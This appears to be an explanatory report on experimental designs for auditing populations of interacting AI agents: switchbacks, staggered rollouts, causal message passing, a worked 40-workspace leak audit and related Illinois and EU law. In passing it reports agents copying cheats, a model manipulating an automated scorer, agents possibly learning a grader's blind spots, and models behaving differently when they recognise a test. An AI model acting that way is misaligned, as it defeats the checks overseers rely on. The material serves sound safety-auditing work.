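They also give an exact randomization test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect at any time. The test recomputes the estimate for every possible series of flips. Four flips have 16 possible results, and reversing every flip gives an equally large estimate with the opposite sign, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/16. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six flips, and under the best schedule the experiment then lasts eight times as long as the carryover. If carryover lasts a month, that is eight months.

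### Carryover and burn-in

In many systems, carryover fades gradually and has no fixed end. Hu and Wager assume geometric mixing, meaning the influence of past treatment shrinks by at least a constant factor each period.

Suppose the long-run share of agents that break a rule is 45% with a new prompt and 5% without it. After a switch, the gap between the current rate and the new long-run rate halves every hour. The auditor flips a fair coin every four hours to decide whether the population has the prompt for the next four-hour block, so a block starts on average at 25%, halfway between the two long-run rates.

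| Hour of the block | Average rate with the prompt | Average rate without it | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 15.0% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 30.0 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 7.5% | 35.0 |
| 4 | 43.8% | 6.3% | 37.5 |

The true effect is 40 points, but the average over all four hours is 30.6. One remedy is to discard the first $b$ hours (the burn-in period) of every block and compare the averages of the remaining hours. Discarding two hours raises the estimate to 36.3. Another is to use longer blocks. Blocks of 24 hours give 38.3 without discarding anything, but a 12-day experiment then has 12 coin flips instead of 72.

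Hu and Wager show that, without burn-in, the error can be guaranteed to shrink no faster than $T^{-1/3}$ as the experiment's length $T$ grows, so halving the error takes an experiment about eight times as long. With a suitable burn-in, the error shrinks almost as fast as $T^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes a little more than four times as long. This improvement requires the treatment effect to be about the same in the discarded and retained hours. If the auditor always switches at midnight and discards the next six hours, the result describes only what the prompt does between 6 a.m. and midnight.

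They therefore also propose a corrected estimator that restores some of the burn-in data. When two successive coin flips agree, nothing has switched, so the first hours of the second block are usable. The estimator gives these hours about double weight to make up for the blocks where a switch occurred. In the example, this raises the estimate from 36.3 to 37.7 points and gives every hour of the day its proper weight.

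Carryover can also bias the comparison towards the worse policy. In one of Hu and Wager's examples, a careful dispatching rule keeps drivers in useful places, while a greedy rule always sends the nearest driver. Just after a switch from the careful rule to the greedy one, the greedy rule benefits from the driver positions left by the careful rule. A prompt that tells coding agents to work fast could similarly benefit from a codebase kept tidy under an earlier prompt.

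*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that regular cycles, correlated events and simultaneous interventions, as well as carryover, can affect how well a switchback performs. For example, an agent population may get different tasks at weekends or a model update mid-experiment. Even a perfect switchback measures the effect only under the conditions in which it ran. Hu and Wager point out that an experiment in December does not necessarily show what would happen in July.

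### When agents remember

Geometric mixing excludes systems in which the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. This is a serious restriction for AI agents, because many keep notes, edit shared files and merge code that stays in place after the auditor withdraws the prompt that led to it.

Suppose 30 of the 40 points in the example come through a shared notebook. Agents with the new prompt write bad advice in it, nobody deletes the advice, and every agent reads it. Once the first block with the prompt has filled the notebook, 45% of agents break the rule with the prompt and 35% without it. The estimated effect from the switchback will therefore be about 10 points. Discarding more hours doesn't help, because the rate without the prompt never returns to 5%.

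Agents can also carry habits forward without a shared notebook. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated more often on the next, even though the new problem came with an empty record.

An auditor who controls the storage can keep a separate set of notes and files for each condition and load the matching set at every switch. But this doesn't undo changes outside the system, such as emails that agents have already sent.

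Users also remember earlier responses. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to ask for something harder next. On the second request, 80 of the better model's 90 remaining users bring a difficult task, compared with 10 of 90 for the other model. The better model then succeeds on 72.2% of requests and the other on 83.3%, although the better model is stronger on difficult tasks and equally good at routine ones. Averaged over both requests, the better model is about 5.6 points behind. If the experimenter discards the first request as burn-in, the gap doubles to 11.1 points.

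Running the experiment longer may not help either. In a simple linear model of this feedback between users and models, Li finds that the variance of the estimated difference falls over time if the feedback is weak but grows exponentially if it is strong.

### Staggered rollouts

If the effects of a treatment can't be undone, the auditor can use a staggered rollout, which never withdraws the treatment. A growing random share of the population gets it, and the auditor measures the average outcome at each stage. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of a five-day rollout at LinkedIn to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of users. Companies often release features this way so that a harmful change reaches only a few people at first.

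The aim is to predict the average outcome at 100% from these early stages, which requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. The simplest is a straight line. Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, assume that influences add up:

$$y_i(z) = \alpha_i + \beta_i z_i + \sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_{ki} z_k$$

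Here $\alpha_i$ is agent $i$'s outcome when nobody is treated, $\beta_i$ is its own effect, and $\gamma_{ki}$ is the effect on it of treating agent $k$. Each pair of agents can have a different $\gamma_{ki}$, and the auditor doesn't need to know any of them. If a randomly chosen share $p$ of the agents is treated, the average outcome rises in proportion to $p$ on average, so the whole-population effect is

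$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\bar{Y}_p - \bar{Y}_0}{p}$$

where $\bar{Y}_0$ is the average before the rollout. If 5% of agents break a rule at first and 13% do when a fifth of them have the prompt, the estimate is $(13 - 5)/0.2 = 40$ points.

The additive model allows effects to spread from agent to agent through the network, as long as each step is linear. Yu and colleagues say the model fails when effects level off after a certain number of neighbours have the treatment, or appear only once enough of them do. Yes-or-no outcomes also violate linearity, so a severity score suits the method better.

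Cortez and colleagues extend the idea to curves. Suppose some effects occur only when two particular agents are both treated. If each agent is treated independently with probability $p$, both are treated with probability $p^2$, so the average outcome is quadratic in $p$. If effects can depend on up to $\beta$ agents at once, the average is a polynomial of degree $\beta$ in $p$. The auditor needs $\beta + 1$ measurements, including one before the rollout, to determine the curve and extend it to $p = 1$.

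For example, let the average rate of rule-breaking be $0.05 + 0.10p + 0.30p^2$. The whole-population effect is again 40 points. The rate is 5% at the start, 6.3% when a tenth of the agents have the prompt, and 8.2% when a fifth do. A straight line through the first and last values gives an effect of only 16 points. The quadratic through all three gives

$$35 \times 5 - 80 \times 6.3 + 45 \times 8.2 = 40$$

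The large weights make the estimate very sensitive to errors in the measured rates. If each of the three rates has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 98 points. With stages at 25% and 50% instead, the standard deviation is about 10 points. Cortez and colleagues show that the variance grows roughly in proportion to $(\beta/p)^{2\beta}$, where $p$ is the final treated share. They suggest choosing a low degree when the right one is unknown, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it.

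*Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) shows that assigning treatment by well-chosen clusters may improve the estimate if the experimenter knows something about the network.

A low-degree polynomial fitted to the early stages of a rollout cannot predict a sudden change that begins later. Suppose 100 agents together raise 25 alerts a day, a new prompt would make each agent raise one a day, and human reviewers can check 50 a day. When a fifth of the agents have the prompt, they all raise 40 alerts a day between them, and the reviewers can check every one. The number of unchecked alerts has been zero at every stage so far, so the fitted polynomial predicts that it will stay at zero. But giving every agent the prompt would produce 100 alerts a day and leave 50 of them unchecked.

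A rollout also makes it hard to separate the effect of the treated share from other changes over time. If the agents' tasks get harder during the rollout, the increase in failures will look like an effect of the prompt. Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating such trends from units that the treatment has not yet affected, but a population in which everyone influences everyone has no such units. Their model also assumes that influence doesn't change over time. If agents take a week to adopt one another's habits and each stage lasts a day, every measurement will come too early to capture the full effect of its stage.

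### What small changes in the treated share reveal

Sometimes an auditor only has to decide whether to raise the share of treated agents from 20% to 25%, and may not need to predict the result of treating everyone. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* shows how the effect of such a small increase relates to the effects on individual agents.

Suppose each agent gets the treatment independently with probability $\pi$. The average direct effect is the own effect, averaged over agents and over the random treatments of the others. For the average indirect effect, add up the changes that one agent's treatment causes in all the other agents, then average this total over agents:

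$$\text{AIE}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{E}\big[y_j(z_i = 1, Z_{-i}) - y_j(z_i = 0, Z_{-i})\big]$$

The two effects sum to the slope of the average outcome, as they did in the 100-agent example:

$$\text{ADE}(\pi) + \text{AIE}(\pi) = \frac{d}{d\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar{Y}]$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let agent $k$ have its own treatment probability $\pi_k$. The expected outcome of agent $j$ is then

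$$\pi_k\,\mathbb{E}[y_j(z_k = 1, Z_{-k})] + (1 - \pi_k)\,\mathbb{E}[y_j(z_k = 0, Z_{-k})]$$

so its slope with respect to $\pi_k$ is exactly the effect on agent $j$ of treating agent $k$. Raising everyone's probability slightly adds up these slopes for all $k$. The terms with $k = j$ make up the direct effect and the rest make up the indirect effect. The argument needs independent coin flips, because otherwise changing one agent's probability could also change how likely the others are to be treated.

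The slope applies only at the current value of $\pi$. In the quadratic example it is $0.10 + 0.60\pi$, which is 0.10 when nobody has the prompt and 0.70 when everybody does. To get the whole-population effect, the auditor would have to add up the slopes over the whole range:

$$\int_0^1 \big[\text{ADE}(\pi) + \text{AIE}(\pi)\big]\,d\pi$$

With the overloaded reviewers, the slope is zero until a third of the agents have the prompt. Above that point, unchecked alerts rise at a rate of 75 per unit of $\pi$, which adds $75 \times 2/3 = 50$ unchecked alerts by the time every agent has the prompt. An auditor who measures the slope at 20% correctly finds that giving the prompt to a few more agents would do no harm, but learns nothing about this later increase.

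### Small perturbations when influence runs through an aggregate

Measuring the slope by changing the treated share of the whole population is slow because each day gives only one observation. In *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, Wager and Xu (2019) present a faster method for systems where participants affect one another only through a single aggregate, such as the total supply in a market or the congestion on a road.

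Wager and Xu first explain why an ordinary trial is misleading in such systems. Suppose a government wants to know how many more people would attend college if everyone got a subsidy. In a small trial, enrolment rises because the subsidy makes college cheaper. But if everyone got the subsidy, there would be many more graduates, which would lower graduates' earnings and make college less attractive. In one analysis that Wager and Xu cite, ignoring this effect made the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

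Their main example is a platform that sets payments to suppliers, who compete for a limited number of customers. The platform changes each supplier's payment by a tiny random amount:

$$p_i = p + \zeta\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ with equal probability}$$

About half the payments go up and half go down, so total supply barely changes. Comparing the two halves shows how a supplier responds to its own payment while the market stays the same. Wager and Xu then use a model of the market to work out how total supply would change if everyone's payment changed, and combine the two results to get the slope. The platform can then move the payment in the better direction and repeat.

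An example with agents shows the calculation. Agents share a queue, and the operator charges their token budgets for each request. When one agent's charge rises by one token, it sends two fewer requests an hour. If everyone's charge rises, the queue gets shorter, which encourages agents to send more requests. Suppose each request per agent adds a second to the wait, and each second of waiting makes an agent send half a request fewer. The total change $x$ in requests per agent then satisfies

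$$x = -2 - 0.5x$$

so $x$ is about −1.33. A trial on a few agents would give −2 and overstate the effect of the charge by half.

To use this formula, the auditor must know how agents respond to waiting. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, solve the same problem for markets by adding a small random shift to the price each participant faces. The shifts average zero and get smaller as the market grows, so they don't disturb the market price in the limit. With a queue, the auditor could move some agents slightly forward and others slightly back.

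These methods need a large population in which no single agent matters much. They would be a poor fit for Anthropic's simulated market, where three to eight sellers matched one another's prices to the penny, so changing one seller's price could change all the others. The result is also a slope, with the same limits as an estimate from any other small change.

### Causal message passing

Switchbacks discard the period just after a change, but how a population moves from one level to another contains information about how its members influence each other. Causal message passing, which Shirani and Bayati introduced in 2024 and Shirani and colleagues later extended, uses this information to predict the effects of untried treatments.

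The method starts from a recursion for each agent's outcome:

$$Y_{t+1}^i = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(A^{ij} + B_t^{ij}\big)\,g_t\big(Y_t^j, W_{t+1}^j\big) + h_t\big(Y_t^i, W_{t+1}^i\big) + \epsilon_t^i$$

$Y_t^i$ is agent $i$'s outcome at time $t$, and $W_t^i$ is 1 if the agent is treated at that time. $A^{ij}$ is the lasting part of agent $j$'s influence on agent $i$, and $B_t^{ij}$ is the part that varies over time. The functions $g_t$ and $h_t$ describe how agents respond to others and to their own situation, and $\epsilon_t^i$ is noise.

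Estimating all these influences would be hopeless. But if the population is large and each agent's outcome depends on many small, independent influences, the details average out. In the simplest version, the population average $\bar{Y}_t$ depends only on its previous value and the treated share $p_t$:

$$\bar{Y}_{t+1} = \delta + \theta\bar{Y}_t + \tau p_{t+1} + \lambda\bar{Y}_t\,p_{t+1}$$

The auditor estimates the four coefficients by ordinary regression on the averages over time, then runs the equation forward with $p = 1$ and again with $p = 0$ to predict the path in each case.

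Suppose the true values are $\delta = 0.02$, $\theta = 0.6$, $\tau = 0.16$ and $\lambda = 0$. The rate of rule-breaking is steady at 5% until a fifth of the agents get a new prompt. It then rises to 8.2%, 10.1% and 11.3%, and would settle at 13%. If there is no noise and the auditor knows that $\lambda$ is zero, three steps are enough to find the other coefficients: 5% to 5% before the rollout, then 5% to 8.2% and 8.2% to 10.1%. Under the same equation, the rate would settle at 45% with everyone treated, so the auditor can predict an effect of 40 points without waiting for the rate to settle.

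Real data are noisy, and an experiment with 30 periods gives only about 30 data points for the regression. Shirani and colleagues get more data points by forming many overlapping subgroups of agents with different treatment histories, since each subgroup has its own path. To choose between versions of the equation, they leave out one stage of the experiment, predict it from the others, and keep the version that predicts best. This guards against a poor fit only within the range of treated shares that the experiment covered. If the rollout stops at 60%, this method cannot test whether the equation still holds at 100%.

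The independence assumption is also hard to meet. It requires each agent's influence on another to shrink as the population grows, which isn't true of a single orchestrator that instructs every worker.

### Tests on simulated populations

Shirani and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, where they could find the true effect by also running the population with everyone treated and with no one treated. One environment was a social network of language-model agents. The reported experiment had 1,000 agents, although the introduction mentions thousands, and ran on GPT-3.5 for 30 periods. Producing the experimental results and the true effect took about 100,000 model calls, and limits on access to the model kept the researchers to ten runs.

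Each agent had a personality based on US census data and two interests, such as sports or politics. The treatment changed the agent's feed from a random order to one that favoured posts its friends had engaged with. The outcome was the number of likes and replies the agent gave. The treatment reached 20% of agents for the first ten periods, then 50%, then 80%.

Causal message passing estimated the whole-population effect with less bias and variance than the two standard estimators, the difference in means and Horvitz-Thompson. The other environments included opinions spreading through real friendship networks of up to 42,971 people, an auction, New York taxi routes and a data centre. In several of these, the standard estimators did not reliably get even the sign of the effect right.

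The comparison is a weak test of the method because both standard estimators miss most of the spillover. Methods designed for the whole-population effect, such as the polynomial rollout estimator, would have been a harder test. The researchers also used their knowledge of each environment to narrow the candidate equations. The experiment shows that the method can work when language models produce the behaviour, but liking and replying to posts is much simpler than what deployed agents do with code, files and long-term memory.

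### Populations that mix people and unidentified agents

On a public platform, the auditor may not know which accounts are AI agents. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) adapts causal message passing to estimate an intervention's effect on humans alone. The method requires only a probability $Q_i$ that each account is human, for example from a classifier.

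These probabilities reveal little about any single account, but their average over a large group gives the group's share of humans quite accurately. Overman and colleagues therefore form groups that differ in their share of humans and in how much treatment they received. They fit one recursion to the paths of all the groups, with separate baselines and treatment effects for humans and AI agents. They then use it to predict the outcome for an all-human group.

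They tested this on a simulated dating platform with 200 users, half "humans" and half bots, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt described the humans as optimistic and the bots as cynical. The treatment replaced one of the four discussion threads in a user's feed with a success story about a couple who met on the platform. The outcome was how many of the four threads the user liked or replied to.

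When everyone got the treatment, human engagement rose by an average of 0.505 threads and bot engagement fell by 0.418, so the average over all users rose by only 0.043. An experimenter who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the success stories had almost no effect.

A calculation that ignores feedback shows how comparing the groups separates the two effects. In a group with 80% humans, the average effect would be $0.8 \times 0.505 - 0.2 \times 0.418 = 0.32$. In a group with 20% humans, it would be −0.23. Extending the line through these two points to 100% humans gives 0.505 again.

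In the test, the treatment reached 20%, 50% and then 80% of users over 12 rounds. With a classifier of medium quality, the average absolute error in the estimated human effect was 0.037. The five comparison methods all gave estimates near zero, and four of them had the wrong sign in the last round. The best classifier produced a larger error in the last round than the medium one, at −0.159 compared with −0.061. Overman and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer users but leaves less of the variation between groups that the method relies on.

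The simulation favoured the method, because the researchers wrote the opposite reactions into the prompts and the classifier's average was always correct. If a real classifier mistook many sophisticated bots for people, the estimated share of humans would be wrong in every group, and so would the estimated effect. A safety auditor could instead set the share of humans to zero in the fitted recursion to predict how the unidentified AI agents respond.

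## Choosing a design for an audit of deployed agents

Developers have mostly tested AI systems one at a time. When Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), they knew of no security tests of leading models that went beyond individual systems. They describe an experiment that shows what testing models separately can miss. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time. When a user split the task between the two, they produced it 43% of the time.

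Newer guidance recommends testing whole systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organizations to assemble the agents as they will deploy them and let them interact over many rounds. They add that such tests still lack agreed methods and standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says current frameworks are only beginning to address deployments with several agents.

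There is no standard procedure, so an auditor has to choose a design for each case. It is best to start with the decision that depends on the audit's result.

### Matching the question to a design

| Question | Effect sought | Suitable design | Main assumption | Access needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this agent a single point of failure? | Effect of removing this agent alone | Repeated runs with and without it, then without all agents that do the same job | The copy has the same backups and workload as the deployed system | A saved state of the whole system | A backup hides the agent's importance |
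| Does bad behaviour spread? | Spillover effect of seeing another agent misbehave | Planted records, then whole copies with different numbers of planted cheats | Deployed agents see such records about as often as the auditor assumes | Control of what agents read, and logs of who reads whose work | Copying starts only above a number of cheats that the auditor never tried |
| Would a safeguard given to all agents work? | Whole-population effect | Whole copies, or random assignment of workspaces | Copies behave like the deployed population, or little influence crosses workspaces | Control of every agent's settings | A shared grader or monitor links treated and untreated workspaces |
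| Did one action cause an incident? | Effect of replacing that action in the recorded situation | Closed-loop replay, compared with a replay of the original action | The saved state is complete and outside services respond as before | A snapshot from just before the action, and the same model version | Chance differences look like an effect |
| Do agents that should be isolated affect one another? | Any spillover effect | Reruns of one copy under several assignments | At least one of these assignments triggers the influence | A copy that includes all shared tools and storage | The copy lacks the channel that links the deployed agents |
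| Can the operator extend a new prompt from 20% to 25% of agents? | Slope of the average outcome at 20% | Small random changes in the treated share | No sudden jump between 20% and 25% | Live outcome data and control of the rollout | A threshold lies just above the tested share |

One investigation may need several of these designs. Suppose an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger. A replay can show whether a different action at that step would have kept the file private. It doesn't show whether retiring the agent would prevent future leaks, because another agent might take over its work and make the same mistake.

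Removing an agent can also stop the system from running. In a safety audit, this can make removal look beneficial, since a stopped system leaks nothing. The auditor should therefore record separately whether the system ran and how safely it behaved.

Besides removing an agent, Reid and colleagues suggest giving the system delayed responses, corrupted results and contradictory tool outputs. Other agents may notice at once that a reviewer has disappeared but continue to trust one that approves everything.

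### An audit of 2,000 agents in 40 workspaces

In this invented example, a company runs 2,000 agents, 50 in each of 40 customer workspaces. Before an agent sends a file outside its workspace, an automated grader checks whether the customer's rules allow it. All the workspaces share this grader. When it is busy, it only scans files quickly and misses more violations. The company is considering a new safeguard that instructs agents to request a second, full check of any file that mentions a customer.

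The company will give the instruction to all its agents or to none, so the auditor needs the whole-population effect. The outcome for each workspace is the share of outgoing files that break the customer's rules. The auditor also records how many permitted tasks the agents complete, because the instruction might make them refuse ordinary work.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited set of possible actions, then making the test more realistic. The auditor runs the pilot on copies of eight workspaces and gives their grader a fifth of its normal capacity, so the load per workspace stays the same. Four of the copies never get the instruction, and the other four get it in half the runs.

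In the four workspaces without the instruction, 4.0% of files break the rules when the other four don't have it either, and 5.5% when they do. The instruction therefore affects workspaces that don't receive it. The extra checks keep the grader busy, so it gives more files from the untreated workspaces only a quick scan. The auditor reserves an equal share of the grader's capacity for each workspace and repeats the pilot. The rates are then 4.0% and 4.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

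Equal reservations work here because the workspaces have similar workloads. If workloads differed a lot, busy workspaces in a common queue could use capacity that quiet ones left free, and equal reservations would no longer match the deployed system.

Before the main experiment, the auditor writes down the exposure mapping:

$$f(z, \theta_i) = z_{w(i)}$$

Here $w(i)$ is agent $i$'s workspace, and $z_{w(i)}$ is 1 if that workspace has the instruction. The formula means that an agent's behaviour may depend on whether its own workspace has the instruction, but not on which other workspaces do. Beside the formula, the auditor lists the evidence for this assumption: the grader's capacity is now divided, the grader keeps no memory of earlier files, and the logs record no messages or shared files between workspaces. The auditor also lists what could make the assumption wrong, such as a contractor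 who works for two customers and copies text between them.

The main experiment can't test this assumption well because every workspace has almost the same number of treated workspaces around it. The pilot tests it better because it kept four workspaces untreated while changing the treatment of the others, though no test can detect every violation.

For the randomization, the auditor pairs workspaces that had similar rates of rule-breaking in the previous month and flips a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the instruction. Suppose the rates vary between workspaces with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.63 points. If the outcomes within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers it to 0.45. The smallest effect that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting is then about

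$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.45 \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

which would be a fall from 4.0% to 2.7%.

The grader should not measure the outcome, because the instruction may change how well the grader detects violations. Suppose 4% of files break the rules in both groups. If the grader catches 80% of the violations in untreated workspaces but only 60% in treated ones, the recorded rates will be 3.2% and 2.4%, and the instruction will appear to have cut violations by a quarter even though it had no effect on them.

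Agents may also try to influence an automated grader. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents about attacks on language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another model to score the reviews, and in none when it expected a human.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking firm rules with deterministic programs, and comparing a language model's judgements with those of people on critical cases. In this audit, a simple program compares each file's recipient with the customer's list of permitted recipients. People who don't know which workspaces have the instruction then review a random sample of files from both groups.

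The audit lasts four weeks. The auditor leaves the first week out of the final comparison because the agents' memories still contain habits from before the instruction. The stopping rule has two parts:

- If any agent leaks confidential data, the operator immediately pauses its workspace. The workspace stays in its assigned group for the analysis, because dropping it would make the group with more leaks look safer.
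- At the end of each of the first three weeks, the auditor checks whether treated workspaces are doing worse than untreated ones. If the one-sided p-value is below 0.01, the audit stops.

These weekly checks can stop the audit only for harm, so they don't raise the chance of wrongly concluding that the safeguard works. If the auditor instead stopped at the first weekly p-value below 0.05, a safeguard with no effect would appear to have one in about 13% of four-week audits.

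Suppose 1.9% of files break the rules in treated workspaces and 4.1% in untreated ones. The auditor reports a reduction of 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 based on the 20 pairs. The share of permitted tasks completed falls from 94% to 91%. The auditor also reports the exposure mapping, the model version, any paused workspaces and the grader's capacity. If the company later adds 20 customers without expanding the grader, the result may no longer hold.

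Results can also become outdated even if nobody changes the audited agents. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, but six months later may be competing with dozens that use different strategies. They recommend updating tests regularly to match current conditions and comparing an agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

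### When no serious incident occurs

Suppose that no agent leaked confidential data during the four weeks. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each workspace independently has a probability $p$ of an incident in four weeks, the chance of no incident in 40 workspaces is $(1-p)^{40}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

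The result is therefore still compatible with an incident rate of about 7% per workspace, which would mean incidents in about three of the company's 40 workspaces every four weeks.

This limit is the same however many agents each workspace contains. An auditor who counted all 2,000 agents as independent would get a much lower upper limit, 0.15% per agent. But a workspace with 50 independent agents at that risk has a 7.2% chance of at least one incident. If all the agents in a workspace fail together, each agent's risk could be as high as 7.2%.

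Counting weeks separately doesn't lower the limit either. With 160 incident-free workspace-weeks, the limit is 1.9% per week, which again comes to 7.2% over four weeks. Only more independent workspaces or a longer audit can lower the limit for a given length of time.

| Independent workspaces with no incident | Highest compatible incident rate per workspace |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
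| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only 20 workspaces had the new instruction, so the upper limit for workspaces with the safeguard is about 14%. The shared grader could weaken the evidence further. In the extreme case, a flaw in the grader would cause incidents in all 40 workspaces or in none, so the audit would amount to a single observation and the upper limit would be 95%.

An auditor can learn more by measuring the steps that lead to an incident. Suppose agents attempted 120 leaks during the audit, an average of three per workspace, and the grader caught them all. To find out how often the grader misses a leak, the auditor plants 3,000 known leaks in a copy of the system, and the grader misses six. The estimated number of successful leaks per workspace is then

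$$3 \times \frac{6}{3{,}000} = 0.006$$

or 0.6%. Allowing for uncertainty in the grader's miss rate raises the upper limit to about 1.2%, if the attempt rate stays the same.

This estimate is much lower than 7% because it uses more information, but it also assumes that the grader misses planted leaks as often as real ones. That assumption could fail if agents learn the grader's weaknesses and choose leaks it tends to miss. The miss rate also depends on workload. For human reviewers, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch under the workload they face in deployment.

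### Testing live agents without causing harm

The audit in the worked example added a safeguard. Removing one from live agents is riskier, and the more effective the safeguard is, the more harm its removal does. Suppose a monitor lowers the chance of a serious leak from 20% to 2% per workspace. An audit that switched it off in 20 workspaces would cause 3.6 additional leaks on average, raising the expected number from 0.4 to 4.

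A stopping rule limits such harm but cannot undo it. Reid and colleagues point out that once data reaches another organization, the original owner cannot control what the recipient's agents do with it. The auditor should therefore test removing important safeguards only on copies of the agents, with invented customers and no way to send anything outside.

Several designs are safer for live agents:

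- The auditor randomizes an additional safeguard and leaves the existing ones in place for everyone.
- If the operator can't install a safeguard everywhere at once, the auditor uses a staggered rollout and randomizes the order of the workspaces.
- A second monitor keeps the power to block dangerous actions while the auditor switches off the one under test. The auditor counts how many actions only the second monitor stopped.

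When the backup monitor blocks an action, the audit cannot observe what would have followed. For example, if other agents would have learned a new technique from a blocked leak, the audit will miss that spread. The count is therefore a good measure of how many dangerous actions get past the other safeguards, but a poor measure of the total harm they would cause.

Testing copies of the agents is safer for everyone outside the test, but models may recognize a test and behave differently, so auditors need to compare the results with live data wherever that is safe.

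### Missing logs and agents from other companies

An outside auditor may know what each agent did but not which messages and files it read. Hammond and colleagues note that studies of group behaviour may depend on information about deployed agents that neither third parties nor other model providers have. Without records of what each agent read, the auditor can't calculate its exposure to its neighbours or replay an incident faithfully. Comparing whole copies or isolated workspaces doesn't require such detailed records, but the auditor still needs some evidence that the copies or workspaces are isolated from one another.

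Outsiders can also run experiments with their own agents on a public platform. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for one week and varied their personality descriptions, models and operating rules. An agent with a terse personality averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one with an explanatory personality averaged 261.

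Each configuration had only one agent. Roughly 400 sessions per agent give a precise average for that agent, but don't show how much two agents with the same configuration would differ. The experiment also measured how the researchers' own agents behaved, but not how those agents affected the rest of the platform.

An auditor may not know how many independent participants an open platform has. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million Moltbook agents. An auditor who randomizes individual accounts may therefore give different treatments to agents that share instructions and memory. Randomizing by owner would avoid this problem, but only if the auditor can identify the owners.

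When agents belong to several companies, no single company can test the whole system. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, a company can simulate the others' agents, perhaps with copies of its own, but the results depend heavily on how realistic the simulated agents are.

A company that tests its agents only with copies of themselves could easily overestimate or underestimate how well they would cooperate with another company's agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of agents played a repeated cooperation game, with all the agents in a group running on the same older model. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Cooperation among GPT-4 agents started near 70% and declined, and among Gemini agents it was often below 60%.

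Companies may be reluctant to hold joint tests because their agents are commercially sensitive. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help coordinate these tests, for example through AI safety institutes. Each company could supply its agent as a sealed service to a neutral auditor. The auditor would randomly choose which version of each agent takes part in a run, and each company would see only its own agent's logs. With three companies and two versions of each agent, there are only eight combinations, so the auditor could test them all.

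Cooperation of this kind has some precedent. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. An audit would be harder to arrange because the companies would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure and who may publish it.

### What current law requires

On July 6, 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act goes further than the earlier laws in California and New York by requiring independent audits. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on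 January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks, transparency and related duties. A safety framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Among other topics, the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

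Neither the framework requirements nor the audit requirements call for tests of interacting agents. A developer could promise such tests in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check whether it had kept the promise.

The Illinois auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe the methods used, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Readers should then be able to see whether the audit included experiments on groups of agents, unless the developer redacts that information.

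Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider follows the law if the information already requested is insufficient (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the rules for general-purpose models become enforceable on August 2, 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones. The AI Office's power to evaluate new models therefore began in August 2026.

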